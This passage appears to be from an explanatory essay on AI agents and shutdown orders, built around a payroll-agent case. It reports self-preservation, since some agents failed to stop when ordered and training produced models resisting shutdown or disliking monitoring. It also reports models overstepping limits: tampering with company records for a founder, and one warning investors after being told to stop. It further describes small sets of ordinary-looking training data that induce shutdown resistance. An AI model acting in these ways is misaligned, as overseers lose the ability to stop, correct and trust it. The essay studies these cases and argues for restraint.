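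Biyani and colleagues made their tests more realistic by using recorded developer sessions. Two other models rated how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The developer sessions averaged 0.79 after the order to stop, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of genuine use. The two benchmark sets scored 0.95 and 0.98. Some agents still failed to stop in the developer sessions, so the noncompliance can't all be due to tests that look artificial.

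### Attitudes picked up in training

Training can affect how a model responds to shutdown before anyone tells it a story about an operator. *Story Imprinting* showed that models can pick up habits from fictional characters, but the training text doesn't have to be a story or be about shutdown. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking examples that change a small model's behavior in unexpected ways. They found 6,575 such sets for eight behaviors, including resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the sets predicted the side effect correctly 63% of the time, and a leading language model was right 86% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Because the search was designed to find such sets, it doesn't show how often harmless-looking data has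 these effects.

A model trained to claim that it is conscious might be quicker to cast a halted agent as a victim. This is a guess, because the evidence concerns what models say about themselves. *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) summarizes experiments in which Chua and colleagues trained models on text claiming to be conscious. The models then expressed sadness about shutdown and a dislike of having their reasoning monitored, although the training text mentioned neither. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1, and the models remained cooperative on practical tasks.

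### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should treat the people overseeing them. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as Lynch and colleagues quote it, the model should not deceive its overseers or secretly sabotage their work. It may object openly by declining or by choosing to "raise concerns before undertaking a task". The version of OpenAI's Model Spec that they quote bars a model from pursuing extra goals of its own, including "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality". In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that the most basic is faithfulness to human intent and that human oversight still applies.

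Under either document, the payroll agent could tell the operator why it had opened the folder and when the clerk's deadline was. It should then stop, even if it disagreed.

Overseers, however, can be mistaken or even dishonest. In one of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, a startup founder asks an agent to help hide from his investors that he paid himself $35,000. GPT-5.5 tampered with company records in 13 of 20 runs and DeepSeek V4 in all 20, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. But in another run, GPT-5.5 warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues think the agent should have refused further help and taken no other action, because it could be mistaken about the founder's guilt.

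The main argument for this restraint is that an agent often knows only some of the facts. If its view of who is in the wrong depends on how someone describes the conflict, it shouldn't take drastic action based on that view. The same weakness could make it trust a dishonest overseer, so it also needs to be able to refuse. Refusing may still leave the investors unprotected, and stopping is safer only when it does less lasting harm than carrying on. That is usually the case for an agent running payroll, but it might not be for one coordinating ambulances.

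### Whether the agent's own interests count

So far the agent's interests have played no part in the verdict on the payroll case. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, but in October 2026 it announced a ban on extreme and pointless cruelty toward them. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, October 2026) contrasts this with the view of Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, that AI systems are not conscious and don't suffer. Suleyman later called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", according to a TechSpot report of December 2026. He argued that models will become very hard to control if they are taught in training that their welfare matters.

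Those arguments are separate. Chua and colleagues' results give the second some support, since their models came to dislike monitoring, but the models kept cooperating, which counts against the stronger claim that they would be hard to control. The results have no bearing on whether models can suffer, because a model could talk constantly about interests it doesn't have, and telling a model about interests it does have could still be dangerous.

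The verdict in the payroll case is the same whoever is right. Even if the agent has interests, pausing it for an hour with its work intact would harm them very little, and 400 people's bank details might have been at risk. Any interests it has would matter much more if the operator had been about to delete it permanently.
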